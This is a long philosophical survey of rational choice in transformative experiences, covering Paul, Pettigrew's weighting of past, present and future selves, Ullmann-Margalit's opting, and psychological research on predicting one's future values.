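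Personal transformation raises a separate problem, which remains even when a person knows how an experience will change them. To isolate it, Pettigrew supposes that he knows how adopting a child would change him. He now values time with friends more than time with family, and still would if he didn't adopt. If he adopted, he would come to value family time more. He is in the same position as Aneri deciding whether to join the police.

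### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes that you can still choose rationally by asking whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you will become, whether the discovery is pleasant or not. You can answer this without knowing how much you would value the new life. On this proposal, you would have the child if you want the discovery more than you want to keep your present life and values.

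Kauppinen, in *What’s So Great About Experience?*, tests the proposal with numbers. Suppose that finding out what it is like to be a particular child's parent is worth 10 to you, and that never finding out what it is like to remain childless costs you 5. Discovery then adds 5 to having a child, and by the same reasoning it takes 5 from not having one. But being a parent might itself be worth anything from −100 to 100, and a childless life anything from 20 to 60. If we call these unknown values *p* and *c*:

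having a child = *p* + 5

not having a child = *c* − 5

The discovery therefore makes a difference only if the childless life would otherwise be better by less than 10. If *p* were −50 and *c* were 40, someone who had a child to find out would end up 80 worse off. Paul suggests leaving *p* and *c* out of the decision, since we can't know them. Kauppinen replies that we could do this, just as we could choose a restaurant for its food and ignore the price, but that it isn't rational to ignore what matters most.

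Another problem is that both options may offer a discovery. Someone who has no children at 35 doesn't know what it is like to have none at 70, so they will learn something new either way. The proposal gives even less help to someone choosing between two unfamiliar lives. Villiger's survey adds a dilemma. If the value of discovery lies in the experience, it is as unknown beforehand as the rest of the experience. If it lies elsewhere, it can be known beforehand, but the unknown value of the experience could still outweigh it.

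Having a child to satisfy one's curiosity also seems unfair to the child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* suggests that Paul could call this a moral objection, one that applies equally to having a child for one's own happiness. This reply seems reasonable, but it doesn't answer Kauppinen. Kauppinen notes that Paul, in correspondence, did not fully endorse the claim that the value of discovery is enough to justify a major life choice.

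Paul's later *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019) puts less emphasis on curiosity and more on what kind of person you want to be. Someone who declines to have children, even though the evidence suggests they would be happier as a parent, need not be confused about their own good. They may want to remain who they are. This is a more plausible reason for a choice than wanting to see what happens. But a wish to be a certain kind of person is a second-order preference, which the experience may change along with their other preferences.

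### Putting probabilities on one's own values

Pettigrew's reply to the first problem is to treat your future utilities as one more thing you are uncertain about. The learner driver doesn't know whether they will pass the test, so they give each result a probability. In the same way, someone who doesn't know how much they would value being a parent can give a probability to each utility function they might turn out to have. If *S* is a possible state of the world and *u* a possible utility function:

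value of an act = sum over all *S* and *u* of P(*S* and *u*, if you do it) × *u*(the act in *S*)

Pettigrew imagines a survey of a large random sample from your population, in which 70 per cent of people give being a parent a high utility and 30 per cent a low one. If you know nothing else, you might reasonably give yourself a 70 per cent chance of valuing it highly. You can then work out whether to have a child without imagining being a parent. Suppose that "high" means 10 and "low" means −5, and that your life without children is worth 4. Having a child has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, which is more than 4, so you should have one. If your chance of valuing it highly were below 60 per cent, you should not.

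Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa make a similar point with an imagined mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, though nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look. So step 3 of Paul's argument is false, because you can have good evidence of how much you would value something without knowing what it is like.

Statistics about other people may still be poor evidence of how an experience will affect you. The philosopher Sarah Moss points out that a statistic applies to you only if you aren't an exception. Suppose that half of the people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who plans to decline one shouldn't assume a 50 per cent chance of finding birth miraculous. With parenthood, it may be far from obvious which traits make a person an exception. How well people can predict their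 reactions is an empirical question, but poor forecasts are a familiar difficulty and don't make rational choice impossible.

Other critics reject step 4. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who helped raise a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like, and Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination could use babysitting as a starting point for imagining it. Paul has replied to Harman that becoming a parent would then not be transformative for that person. This reply preserves Paul's definition, but the argument may then cover fewer real choices than it first seemed to. Paul's position is strongest where nothing in a person's past resembles the new experience, as when someone blind from birth gains sight.

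### Is a choice based on statistics one's own?

Paul accepts that testimony and research can supply the missing value, but thinks that choosing this way alienates people from their own decisions. We want to choose authentically, by looking at each possible life from our own point of view. You can tell a man who has always been blind that green will be his favourite colour, but he still won't know what seeing green is like. Similarly, a woman who has a child because a study predicts that she will be happier doesn't understand the life she is choosing. She may have to give up some of her career, and without that understanding she will find it hard to see why the sacrifice is worth making. Paul compares choosing this way to obeying a moral code or a social group whose values you don't share.

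Pettigrew answers that the person who reads the survey is trying to learn about themselves. They would stop relying on it if they learned that the respondents' values differed drastically from their own in every other part of life, whereas someone who simply deferred to the majority would have no reason to stop. The utilities in the calculation are also the person's own, even if the person has to estimate them, while someone who obeys an alien moral code uses another's utilities.

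This seems a good answer to the charge of alienation, and Paul makes an exception that supports it. According to Villiger, Paul allows that someone can authentically refuse heroin without having tried it, because science shows with very high accuracy that its long-term effects are bad. If relying on strong evidence from other people doesn't alienate us from a decision, it is hard to see why relying on weaker evidence should, though it does make the decision riskier.

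### Ranking options by what one already values

Another reply relies on things whose value we already know. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that parents tend to have less money and sleep, and that many people without children know what it is like to be short of both. So they can form a reasonable, if rough, expectation of being a parent from its familiar parts.

Kauppinen goes further, arguing that the quality of our experience is usually not what matters most in such choices. Achievement and close relationships are good for us too, and we can often tell in advance which option offers more of them. Gauguin couldn't know what leaving his family for Tahiti would be like, but he could know that it would be better for him to become a great artist than to remain a mediocre one. Kauppinen recommends choosing what would best continue one's life story. One couple might have a child because they see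 it as the next stage of their relationship, and another might decline because they have dedicated themselves to a cause. Kauppinen also cites research finding that major events usually affect long-run happiness less than we expect.

The advice is sensible, but it depends on something like an objective list theory of welfare, which desire theorists reject. It also favours lives that build on existing commitments, and a transformative experience may change those commitments.

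*How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* gives a reason for caution if someone replies that they don't much care what being a parent would be like. People tend to give more weight to considerations they can assess, so they may leave an unknown experience out of a decision even if they care about it a lot.

Villiger (2023), in *Rational transformative decision-making*, accepts that the unknown value could outweigh the known ones and tries to control the risk. The method is for people who want the new experience. Suppose the transformative experiences you wanted in the past, such as leaving home and moving abroad, turned out well, and other people's testimony suggests that becoming a parent would too. You can infer that the expected subjective value of becoming a parent is positive, even if you can't tell how large it is. If the known value of having a child is 45 and the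 total value of your best alternative is 40, having a child stays ahead when you add any positive amount to the 45.

This is a neat answer to swamping, but it covers only some choices. It doesn't help if the known value of the new life is 30, because you would then need to know whether the unknown part was worth more than 10. Nor does it help someone who is unsure whether they want a child at all. The track record is also hard to interpret. If moving abroad changed your values, your later satisfaction with the move may partly reflect that change, so it may not show that your earlier self chose well.

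Knowing how bad the alternative is can sometimes be enough to make the choice rational. *A rational route to transformative decisions* argues that we always know the general shape of the range of possible values, and that combining this with what we know about our present life can settle a choice. The philosopher Rachel McKinnon gives a case where this seems right. Many trans people suffer severe depression before they transition and are at risk of suicide. Someone in that position may rationally decide to transition without knowing exactly what it will be like, because going on as they are is so bad.

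### Opting, converting and drifting

Edna Ullmann-Margalit described choices like these long before Paul's book. Her mid-1980s essay *Opting* compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (Oxford University Press, 2021) gives an example of each size of decision. Planning the week's groceries is a middle-sized decision, and weighing costs and benefits works well. Choosing among identical boxes of corn flakes is a small one, and you just pick because you have no reason to prefer any of them. A big decision would be to immerse yourself in a friend's very different culture, knowing that you would probably come to share their tastes, beliefs and habits.

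Ullmann-Margalit uses "opting" to mean making a big decision, one that you know will change the core of what you believe and want, and that you know you can't reverse. The option you reject also keeps a "shadow presence", because you may go on measuring your life against it. Ullmann-Margalit's tentative examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the throne to marry.

Opting changes what Ullmann-Margalit calls a person's rationality base, the beliefs and desires that determine what it is rational for them to do. A person can judge the options only from their present base and can't know what the new one will be like. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that the usual notion of rational choice, choosing what is best, doesn't apply to opting. But people who opt need not be mad, and may still be able to opt reasonably.

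People can also change their lives without opting. Someone who converts knows that their life is about to change but feels they have no choice, and afterwards thinks their old life was wrong. Ullmann-Margalit suspects this is true of the Apostles, and of Tolstoy when he went to live as a peasant. Changing one's religion isn't always converting in this sense. The composer Felix Mendelssohn's father became a Christian to improve his children's prospects, which is closer to opting. Someone who drifts makes a series of small decisions and sees only later that together they were a big one. Callum drifted into becoming a conspiracy theorist by watching one video after another.

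Ullmann-Margalit suggests that a reasonable way to opt, where possible, is to divide the big decision into smaller, reversible steps. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic with an offer from a foreign university can go for a term first. This gives people some experience of the new life before they commit, which also reduces the ignorance that concerns Paul. But people can't have a child on a trial basis. The steps may also change the person who is judging them. After a year abroad, the academic may want to stay partly because the year has changed what they want. Each step would then seem reasonable at the time, as each video did to Callum. Unlike Callum, the academic knows what the steps could lead to and can watch for the change.

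### If every fact could be predicted

A note in *Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit 2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. He had correctly predicted how he would change, but it still isn't obvious whether he chose well, because he didn't want to become that sort of person before he had the child and approved of being one afterwards.

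His case shows which part of Paul's challenge would remain if we could predict everything. Sebo and Paul (2019) separate the problem of lacking evidence about an outcome's value from the problem of whether to choose by your present preferences alone or defer in part to the ones you expect to have. Perfect prediction would solve only the first problem. If you knew exactly how much you would like Vegemite, you could calculate whether to take the bet without knowing how it tastes. To see why the second would remain, suppose the man knew that he now gives 6 to a life without children and 4 to being a parent, and that as a parent he would give them 2 and 9. He would still have to decide which ratings to use.

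Using the later numbers would be simplest, since he will have to live with the result, but Paul objects with the example of a frontal lobotomy. Even if everyone who has had one seems content, and experts correctly predict that you would be too, this is hardly a good reason to have one, because the operation itself produces the contentment. Likewise, the vampires' enthusiasm shows that vampires like being vampires, and it is unclear why that should matter to you while you are human. The philosopher Rebecca Chan applies similar reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should try to believe in God for the sake of infinite happiness. If faith would turn the non-believer into someone else in the sense that matters for self-interest, the believer's happiness would not benefit the non-believer.

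Parents' gladness is open to the same objection, since having a child may be what makes them glad. If we reject the lobotomy but not parenthood, we need some other reason, such as the damage a lobotomy does to a person's ability to think and direct their own life. The diagonal view doesn't remove the problem either. Even if the view is right that the man is better off as a parent, he could accept this beforehand and still prefer not to become that person.

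But using only his present numbers would be too conservative. Pettigrew argues that something has gone wrong if he refuses to adopt merely because the values he would have as a parent are very different from his present ones, especially if those values are reasonable. He can't rely on his second-order preferences either, since they would change too.

Ruth Chang suggests that when a person's reasons don't settle a choice, they can settle it by committing themselves to one option, which gives them a new reason and makes them someone for whom that option is rational. This would explain how two people with the same facts and values could reasonably choose differently, though many philosophers doubt that we can create reasons by an act of will. Those who share that doubt must say how much weight present and future values should each have, for instance by averaging them, and learning more about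 what parenthood is like won't determine the weights.

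## Should the values of past, present and future selves be averaged?

The man who feared becoming boring could use his present ratings, the ones he would have as a parent, or some mixture of the two. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew argues that someone in this position should choose by their aggregate utility, a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. He compares a person to a company made up of these selves, with the present self as the chief executive who decides on behalf of them all and then hands over to the next. This is a theory of rational choice, so accepting it doesn't commit you to a view on whether fulfilling a past wish makes a person's life go better.

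### Alternatives to averaging

Nobody would need an average if people's basic values never changed. Pettigrew accepts that basic values stay the same when someone's taste in ice cream changes, but not in every case. Chinara, a would-be novelist, will care a great deal about having written a book while she is writing it, but will stop caring once she finishes. If her only lasting value were getting what she wants at the time, she would have no reason to start, because she would never have a finished book while she wanted one. Yet spending years working towards something you care about seems quite rational.

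A second alternative relies on second-order preferences. Giang values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, which he would if he spent more time with his friend Gail. Pettigrew agrees that this wish settles what Giang should do. But second-order preferences often change along with first-order ones. It is also unclear why they should take priority, since Giang could also resolve the conflict by no longer wishing he were different.

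The third alternative treats a change of values as a change of belief about what is objectively valuable, a view close to one the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood defends. On this view, Blandine has become confident that physics is worth more than music. She should act on her current beliefs about value, just as she would act on her current beliefs about the weather, because they already take account of what she used to believe. Pettigrew objects that this requires too many objective facts. There would have to be a fact not only about whether destroying the world is worse than scratching a finger, but also about whether a life in physics is better than one in a band, and by exactly how much. Few people believe in such facts, though anyone who does has no need to average the values of different selves.

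This comparison also explains why Pettigrew averages people's values but not their beliefs. Suppose I have to choose for a group. If I listen to everyone's opinion about the facts and then rely on my own, nobody can call that unfair, because we are all trying to get the facts right. But if I rely on my own values, the others can complain that I have ignored what matters to them.

### Which selves judge which outcome

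In Pettigrew's theory, an outcome includes both what happens and how the person's values develop. Only the selves who exist in an outcome judge it:

U(outcome) = a₁ × u₁(outcome) + a₂ × u₂(outcome) + … + aₙ × uₙ(outcome)

Here u₁ to uₙ are the utility functions of the selves who exist in that outcome, and a₁ to aₙ are their weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. If the person is unsure what will happen, they weight each outcome's aggregate utility by the probability they now give that outcome, as the learner driver does.

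Suppose you now rate being a parent at 4 and being childless at 8. If you have a child, you will later rate being a parent at 9. If you don't, you will later rate being childless at 7. To keep things simple, ignore your past selves, and give your present self the same weight *a* in both outcomes:

parenthood = 4*a* + 9(1 − *a*) = 9 − 5*a*

childlessness = 8*a* + 7(1 − *a*) = 7 + *a*

With equal weights, *a* is ½, so childlessness scores 7.5 and parenthood 6.5. Parenthood scores higher only if your present self has less than a third of the weight.

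The example leaves out how the later parent would rate being childless, because that rating makes no difference on Pettigrew's rule. The parent exists only if you have a child, and so helps to judge only that outcome. This may seem odd if the parent would wish they had stayed childless. Pettigrew defends the rule with a choice between two menus. The first comes with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and you get the sorbet. The second comes with a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and you get the chocolate. After either pill you would rather have chocolate than sorbet, but you should obviously choose the first menu, since you will love what you eat. This choice has the same structure as Bykvist's Case 4, in which a woman would prefer the village wherever she lived but would be fond of her life only in the city.

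### Why a weighted average?

There are other ways to combine ratings, such as taking the median or multiplying them together and taking a root. Pettigrew argues for a weighted average on the grounds that a compromise should be no further than necessary from the attitudes it combines. Suppose Omar rates the cinema at 3 and darts at 6, Pepijn rates them at 8 and 9, and Quentin at 6 and 3. Group ratings of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts can't be right, because 6 and 4 would be closer to what each of the three thinks.

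A theorem generalises the example: weighted averages are the only compromises for which no alternative is closer to every member of the group. The theorem requires a way to measure how far apart two sets of ratings are. Pettigrew lists five conditions that such a measure should meet, and only straight-line distance, or a measure that orders distances in the same way, meets all five. One condition is that if two people rank a pair of options in the same order, and one of them then swaps the ratings of those options, the distance between the two people's ratings increases.

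The argument rules out less than it seems to. It gives a reason to avoid compromises that all the selves could agree to improve, but it doesn't determine which weights to use. Even an average that gives all the weight to one self avoids such compromises. Pettigrew also allows the weights to differ between outcomes, so giving all the weight in each outcome to whichever self rates it lowest would still count as a weighted average, though it is a very cautious way to choose.

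### Putting different selves on one scale

We can average the ratings in the parenthood example only if all the selves use the same scale. But the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so we could equally well halve the later parent's ratings or add 3 to each. The table shows how each change affects the choice.

| Later parent's rating of parenthood | Parenthood, equal weights | Childlessness, equal weights | Parenthood wins if the present self's weight is |
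|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.5 | 7.5 | below 1/3 |
| 4.5 (ratings halved) | 4.25 | 7.5 | never low enough |
| 12 (3 added) | 8 | 7.5 | below 5/9 |

In an ordinary group decision with fixed weights, adding 3 to all of one member's ratings wouldn't change the result, because it would raise every option's score by the same amount. Here, adding 3 to the later parent's ratings raises only the score for parenthood, because that self doesn't rate childlessness. We therefore need to fix both the zero and the unit of each self's scale. The philosopher R. A. Briggs raised this problem in 2015. It is serious for Pettigrew's theory, which gives no answer without a common scale.

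The economist John Harsanyi suggested comparing people's utilities by imagining being each of them. You would ask whether it is worse to be your present self and lose your job, or to be your later self and have your child lose theirs. L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience poses its most serious problem here, because she denies that you can accurately imagine the later self's point of view. Pettigrew agrees that it isn't obvious you can, and looks for another method.

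One option is to score everyone's worst outcome 0 and their best outcome 1. But suppose Michael keeps imagining more horrible ways for his life to go. Each one becomes his new 0 and raises the scores of all the outcomes between it and his best, so he would count as valuing a lemon ice cream more just because he had imagined a worse form of torture.

A more promising idea is to find something that the person values equally before and after the change. Aneri might say that joining the police hasn't changed how much she values chocolate ice cream. But we need her ratings of whole outcomes, and any outcome in which she eats chocolate ice cream as a police officer is worth more to her after she joins than before. She can only mean that chocolate ice cream still adds as much to her life as it used to, which fixes the unit of her scale but not its zero point.

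Pettigrew's solution is to compare the change in how much a person values an outcome with the difference between how much she valued two outcomes at one time. Suppose she used to rate life as a police officer who eats vanilla ice cream at 1, and life as one who eats chocolate at 3. If she can judge that her rating of the chocolate eater's life has risen by as much as that old gap, she now rates it at 5. A second comparison of this kind gives another point on her new scale, and two points fix the whole scale, as they do for a thermometer.

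In the parenthood example, the old gap between being a parent and being childless was 4. If the later parent says parenthood has gone up by a little more than that gap, its new rating should be about 9. If they say it has gone up by only an eighth of the gap, the new rating should be 4.5. Comparing the change with the old gap makes the disagreement about scales much easier to understand, and people can often make rough comparisons like this.

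But the later parent is best placed to make the comparison, and you have to choose before you become that parent. You would have to predict what they would say, or ask people who have already had children. Parents may also misremember their earlier lives, as the paralysed people in Brickman's study may have idealised how happy they used to be. The method shows that the comparison makes sense, but not that anyone can make it precisely enough to decide a close case.

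### How much weight should future selves get?

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that pleasures further in the future, like distant objects, only look smaller. If so, it seems irrational to give future selves less weight. Some people reply that they care less about the distant future because they may not live to see it, but this can explain only a little of their preference. If the risk of death were your only reason for preferring one block of chocolate today to two in a week's time, you would have to think you had a 50 per cent chance of dying within the week.

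Derek Parfit offered a better reason for caring less about later selves. Your self next week will share most of your memories, beliefs, hopes and fears, while your self in thirty years may share few of them. You may reasonably care less about the later self because of this weaker connection, much as you may care more about a close friend's pleasure than a stranger's. On this account, time matters only because connections tend to weaken over time. Pettigrew accepts the argument and applies it to the weights, so if you share little with the later parent, you may reasonably give them less than half the weight.

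He also thinks that shared values are a kind of connection, and that you may give more weight to selves whose values are closer to your own. Otherwise, it would be too easy to justify giving up what you care about. Suppose you live in an oppressive society and can either work for modest reforms or learn to like things as they are. You and your past self rate a reformed society at 5 and the present one at 2. Your future self would also rate the reformed society at 5, but would rate the present one at 12 if you learned to like it. With equal weights, reform scores 5 and acceptance scores (2 + 2 + 12) ÷ 3, or about 5.3, so you should learn to like the oppression even though you could have reduced it.

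Pettigrew finds this intolerable. He points out that giving no weight to selves who approve of oppression would not cover milder cases, in which we would say only that someone had sold out. Giving less weight to selves whose values are further from yours covers both kinds of case. The weights will then usually differ between outcomes. In the parenthood example, the later parent's rating of parenthood differs from yours by 5, while the later childless self's rating of childlessness differs from yours by only 1, so the later parent should get less weight.

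Pettigrew claims that this approach also limits the influence of extreme selves. With a fixed weight, Fernando's retired self could outweigh all his other selves if its desire to keep his money were strong enough. If weight falls as values diverge, a more extreme self counts for less. But this works only if the weight falls fast enough. If the retired Fernando's rating doubles and his weight drops by a third, he still has more influence than before. The approach also tends to favour staying as you are, which seems reasonable for someone asked to accept oppression, but less so for someone whose present values are narrow and who would be a better judge after changing.

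### Do past selves get any weight?

Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide what to do now partly by what you wanted ten years ago. The usual counterexample is the dying atheist who asks for a priest. If his past values count for nothing, it seems he should have one, which strikes many people as wrong. Pettigrew suspects that the atheist's values haven't really changed and that fear is tempting him to act against them. Pettigrew compares the atheist with Brenda, another atheist, who is so moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* that she converts. She is fatally injured in a car accident on her way home and asks for a priest. Few people would object, because her change of values seems genuine.

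So the deathbed case gives no reason to count past values, but Pettigrew thinks gratitude sometimes does. Roshni is leaning slightly against going to university, but her late grandmother, who wanted her to go, had given up painting and country walks to teach her. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let this tip the balance. Similarly, Blandine owes her place on the physics course to past selves who stayed in to study while their friends went out. Pettigrew concludes that someone who has justly benefited from the sacrifices of their past selves should give those selves' values some weight. In his short essay, he describes this as something like a moral duty and says we also owe future selves some weight, because our decisions affect them.

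One might reply that the cases differ because Roshni's grandmother died still wanting her to go to university, while Blandine gave up her wish to be a musician. Pettigrew answers that each of Blandine's past selves, like the grandmother, kept its values for as long as it existed. This answer depends on taking talk of selves quite literally. If "a past self" just describes Blandine at an earlier time, she seems free to change her mind without owing herself anything.

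To stop people from creating debts by doing favours, Pettigrew says that an act is a sacrifice only if the person neither expects nor aims at a return. If Blandine practised for years because she wanted to be a musician, she was investing in her own project, so her past selves have no claim on her. The argument also has the odd result that her past selves have a claim only if they studied to leave her free to choose, in which case they have less reason to complain when she chooses physics.

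Even a small weight for the past can change a decision. Suppose that years ago you rated parenthood at 10 and childlessness at 2. If your present and later selves share the remaining weight equally, parenthood scores higher once your past self has more than a ninth of the total weight.

### Can other people exploit your changing weights?

The philosopher Arif Ahmed objected in 2018 that discounting future selves by their connection to you makes you exploitable. Memories of what you are doing now fade quickly, while long-term memories and character traits fade slowly, so your connection to future selves drops steeply at first and then levels off. Suppose you give full weight to today, half to tomorrow, 0.30 to the day 30 days from now and 0.29 to the day after that. You can have two blocks of chocolate on day 30 or three on day 31. Today, you prefer to wait for three, since 3 × 0.29 = 0.87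 and 2 × 0.30 = 0.60. But when day 30 comes, you prefer the two blocks, since two that day are worth 2 and three the next day are worth 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

Someone could use this to take your money. If you start with a promise of two blocks on day 30, you will pay a small fee today to swap it for three on day 31, and another fee on day 30 to swap back. You will then have paid two fees to get what you were already promised. You would avoid this if each extra day reduced the weight by the same proportion, but connections between selves don't weaken so regularly.

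Ahmed assumes that the pattern of discounting should be the same from every date. Pettigrew denies this, because the day your child is born may connect you to the next day's self more strongly than an ordinary day would. But he accepts that a run of ordinary days is enough to cause the problem. The problem also affects his own theory more widely, because if you always give extra weight to your present self, your weights shift whenever a different self becomes the present one, and your preferences may shift with them. Fixed, equal weights would prevent this, but you would then have to give a self fifty years away, with whom you share almost nothing, as much weight as the self making the decision. Pettigrew thinks this would alienate people from their own choices.

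He replies instead that being exploitable doesn't make you irrational. Suppose you prefer a ticket for *Hamilton* in the morning and one for *In the Heights* in the afternoon. A friend with both tickets could charge you for *Hamilton* in the morning, then charge you again to swap it for *In the Heights* in the afternoon. You would have saved money by preferring *In the Heights* all day. But if the friend had let you choose only once, in the morning, preferring *In the Heights* all day would have got you the ticket you actually liked less at the time. So no fixed preference does better than your changing ones in every situation, judged by what you prefer at both times.

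Inconsistent beliefs can lead you to accept bets that together lose you money whatever happens. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40 per cent sure that Andi is under six feet. You will pay £9 for a bet that returns £10 if Andi is under five feet, and accept £4 for a bet on which you pay out £10 if Andi is under six feet. You then lose at least £5 whatever Andi's height. Pettigrew argues that such beliefs are irrational because other probabilities would serve you better on average, however tall Andi is. This argument relies on the value of money to you staying fixed, and nothing stays fixed in the same way when your preferences change.

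This reply works well for the theatre tickets but less well for the chocolate, because all your selves like chocolate equally, and the total amount you eat could serve as a fixed standard. But someone who cares less about distant selves needn't accept that standard. They can also protect themselves by foreseeing that they will want to swap back and refusing to pay the first fee.

### How much guidance does the theory give?

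Bykvist's diagonal view suggests a more basic objection, that the present self shouldn't help to judge a life it won't be leading. If we give all the weight to the later selves, we compare the parent's 9 with the childless self's 7. On Bykvist's view of prudence, parenthood is then the prudent choice, and your present dislike of the idea is irrelevant.

Pettigrew's theory seems better when someone is asked to give up what they love most. Suppose Arneson now rates his life with Sam at 100 and would go on doing so. He rates a life of reading science at 10, but after taking the pill he would rate it at 130. On the diagonal view, he should take the pill, because 130 is more than 100. On Pettigrew's rule, he should refuse it if his present self has more than a quarter of the weight. He can then act on his love for Sam without denying that he would be very satisfied after taking the pill.

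But the theory doesn't say whether his present self should have a quarter of the weight. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that this limits its practical use. Rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1, so Fernando can justify either choice about his pension. Giving more weight to selves closely connected to his present self supports giving to charity, but Burri tests this approach with a reversed case. Fernanda now wants to spend the money on quirky portraits when she retires, but knows that by then she will prefer to give it to charity. If closeness sets the weights, she should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable to give her later self more weight because its values are morally better.

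Burri accepts that Pettigrew could add moral quality to the factors that affect the weights. But the more such considerations we add, the more the result depends on them rather than on the averaging. People may also choose weights to fit a decision they have already made. Burri still recommends the book to people facing hard choices, on the grounds that no work in decision theory could do much better.

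The objection seems right. If the weights can differ between outcomes, parenthood can score anything from 4 to 9 and childlessness anything from 7 to 8, so either can score higher. But the theory can still rank the two outcomes in some cases. If the later parent would rate parenthood below 7, childlessness would score higher whatever the weights. Someone who can't decide how much their future self should count may therefore learn more by finding out how highly that self would rate the life they are considering.

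## How well can people or machines predict what a changed self will value?

To learn how highly your later self would rate a life, you can try to predict how you will change, or get a prediction from another person or a machine. Psychologists have tested how well people make such predictions about themselves, but more of their evidence concerns feelings, tastes or personality than values.

### Do people expect their values to change?

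Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argue that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change. They surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68, nearly all recruited through a television show's website. Some predicted how they would change over the next ten years, and others reported how they had changed over the last ten. They then compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both concern the decade between 30 and 40.

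| What people predicted or recalled | People | Measure | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | Ten-item questionnaire covering five traits | −0.14 |
| Values | 2,717 | Importance of ten basic values, such as security and success | −0.46 |
| Preferences | 7,130 | Whether their favourite music, food, holiday and hobby, and their best friend, were the same | −0.19 |

The negative coefficients mean that people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. For values, the gap narrowed with age but remained among people over 50 (−0.34). Because the three measures differ, the coefficients don't prove that people are worst at predicting their values.

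In a further study of 170 people, one group would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, while another would pay $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago in the coming week. This suggests that people overestimate how long their tastes will last, though someone might also pay less for an old favourite because they have already seen it several times.

People may exaggerate how much they have changed, and Jarrett (2013) objected in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the studies relied on memories when they needed data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues did check this once, using 3,808 adults who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where a higher number means less change, these adults scored 0.52. People's memories of their past personalities implied almost the same figure, 0.51, while their predictions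 implied 0.65. So people seem to remember about the right amount of change and predict too little. But the study includes no equivalent check for values.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection, which Berreby reports. People can expect change without predicting any particular change. If you think each of five favourites has a 40 per cent chance of changing, your best guess for each is that it will stay the same, so you predict no changes even though you expect two on average. Ratings of values raise a similar difficulty. If you now rate security at 5 and think you are equally likely to rate it at 4 or 6 in ten years, your best single guess is 5. You would seem to predict no change, although you are sure your rating will move.

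Quoidbach and colleagues partly answer this with a survey in which 1,163 adults said only how much they had changed "as a person" or expected to change. Here too, people expected less change than older people reported. But the question is so general that we can't tell whether people were thinking of their values.

It may also be reasonable for people to expect less change in the future than in the past. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over ten years but didn't expect this to continue. That fits evidence that openness rises until adolescence and then levels off. Not everyone shows the illusion, either. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* reports that British participants expected their basic values to change less than they remembered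 them changing, while Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered.

The evidence that people underestimate how much they change is stronger for personality. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* compares people's beliefs about change with studies that followed people over time. It finds that people underestimated change in nearly all comparisons involving the five main personality traits, but in only 14 to 36 per cent of those involving characteristics to do with self and identity. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that people get the same things wrong about what they care about as they do about their personalities.

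### Forecasting feelings

Other studies measure how satisfied people expect to be with their lives. *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used three surveys of the same 2,390 American adults, about nine years apart. In the second survey, people rated their lives at 7.98 out of 10 on average and expected to rate them at 8.20 in ten years. In the third, their average rating was 7.94. Only 36 per cent had expected too little change, while 26 per cent had expected too much and 38 per cent were accurate. Adults under 60 tended to be too optimistic, and older adults too pessimistic.

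*Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) reanalysed these surveys and found that, ignoring direction, people had underestimated how much their satisfaction would change by 0.15 points on average. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) found almost the same result when it ignored direction. When it included direction, it found that people had expected 0.26 points more improvement than occurred. Both results can be true, because some people's satisfaction rises while other people's falls. Even sensible forecasters would tend to underestimate the size of the change if they couldn't tell whether their satisfaction would rise or fall.

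These are errors about satisfaction, which can change independently of values. Someone's satisfaction may drop from 8 to 6 after they lose a job they still care about, or stay at 8 while they come to care about family instead of work.

Research on forecasting emotions mostly has the same limit. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) summarises its main finding, the impact bias, which is people's tendency to overestimate how long success will make them happy and setbacks will make them miserable. They do this partly because they focus on the event and forget the rest of their lives, and partly because they don't foresee how well they will cope. This is a reason to give less weight to a confident forecast of lasting misery, but not to ignore it, since people in the German and British panels who became disabled recovered only part of their lost satisfaction.

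A third cause is projection bias, the tendency to assume that one's present state will last. It can affect forecasts of values as well as moods. A hungry shopper shows it by buying too much food for the week. Aneri would show it if she assumed that after years in the police she would care about conformity no more than she does now. But if she predicts the change correctly and still chooses by her present values, she isn't showing projection bias, because she has made no mistake about the future.

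### Talking to a simulated future self

A machine might help people who struggle to imagine their future selves. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 192 people aged 18 to 28 in the United States. Each person named a decision they were unsure about and gave two options, such as law school and medical school. About 80 per cent of the decisions concerned education, careers or moving.

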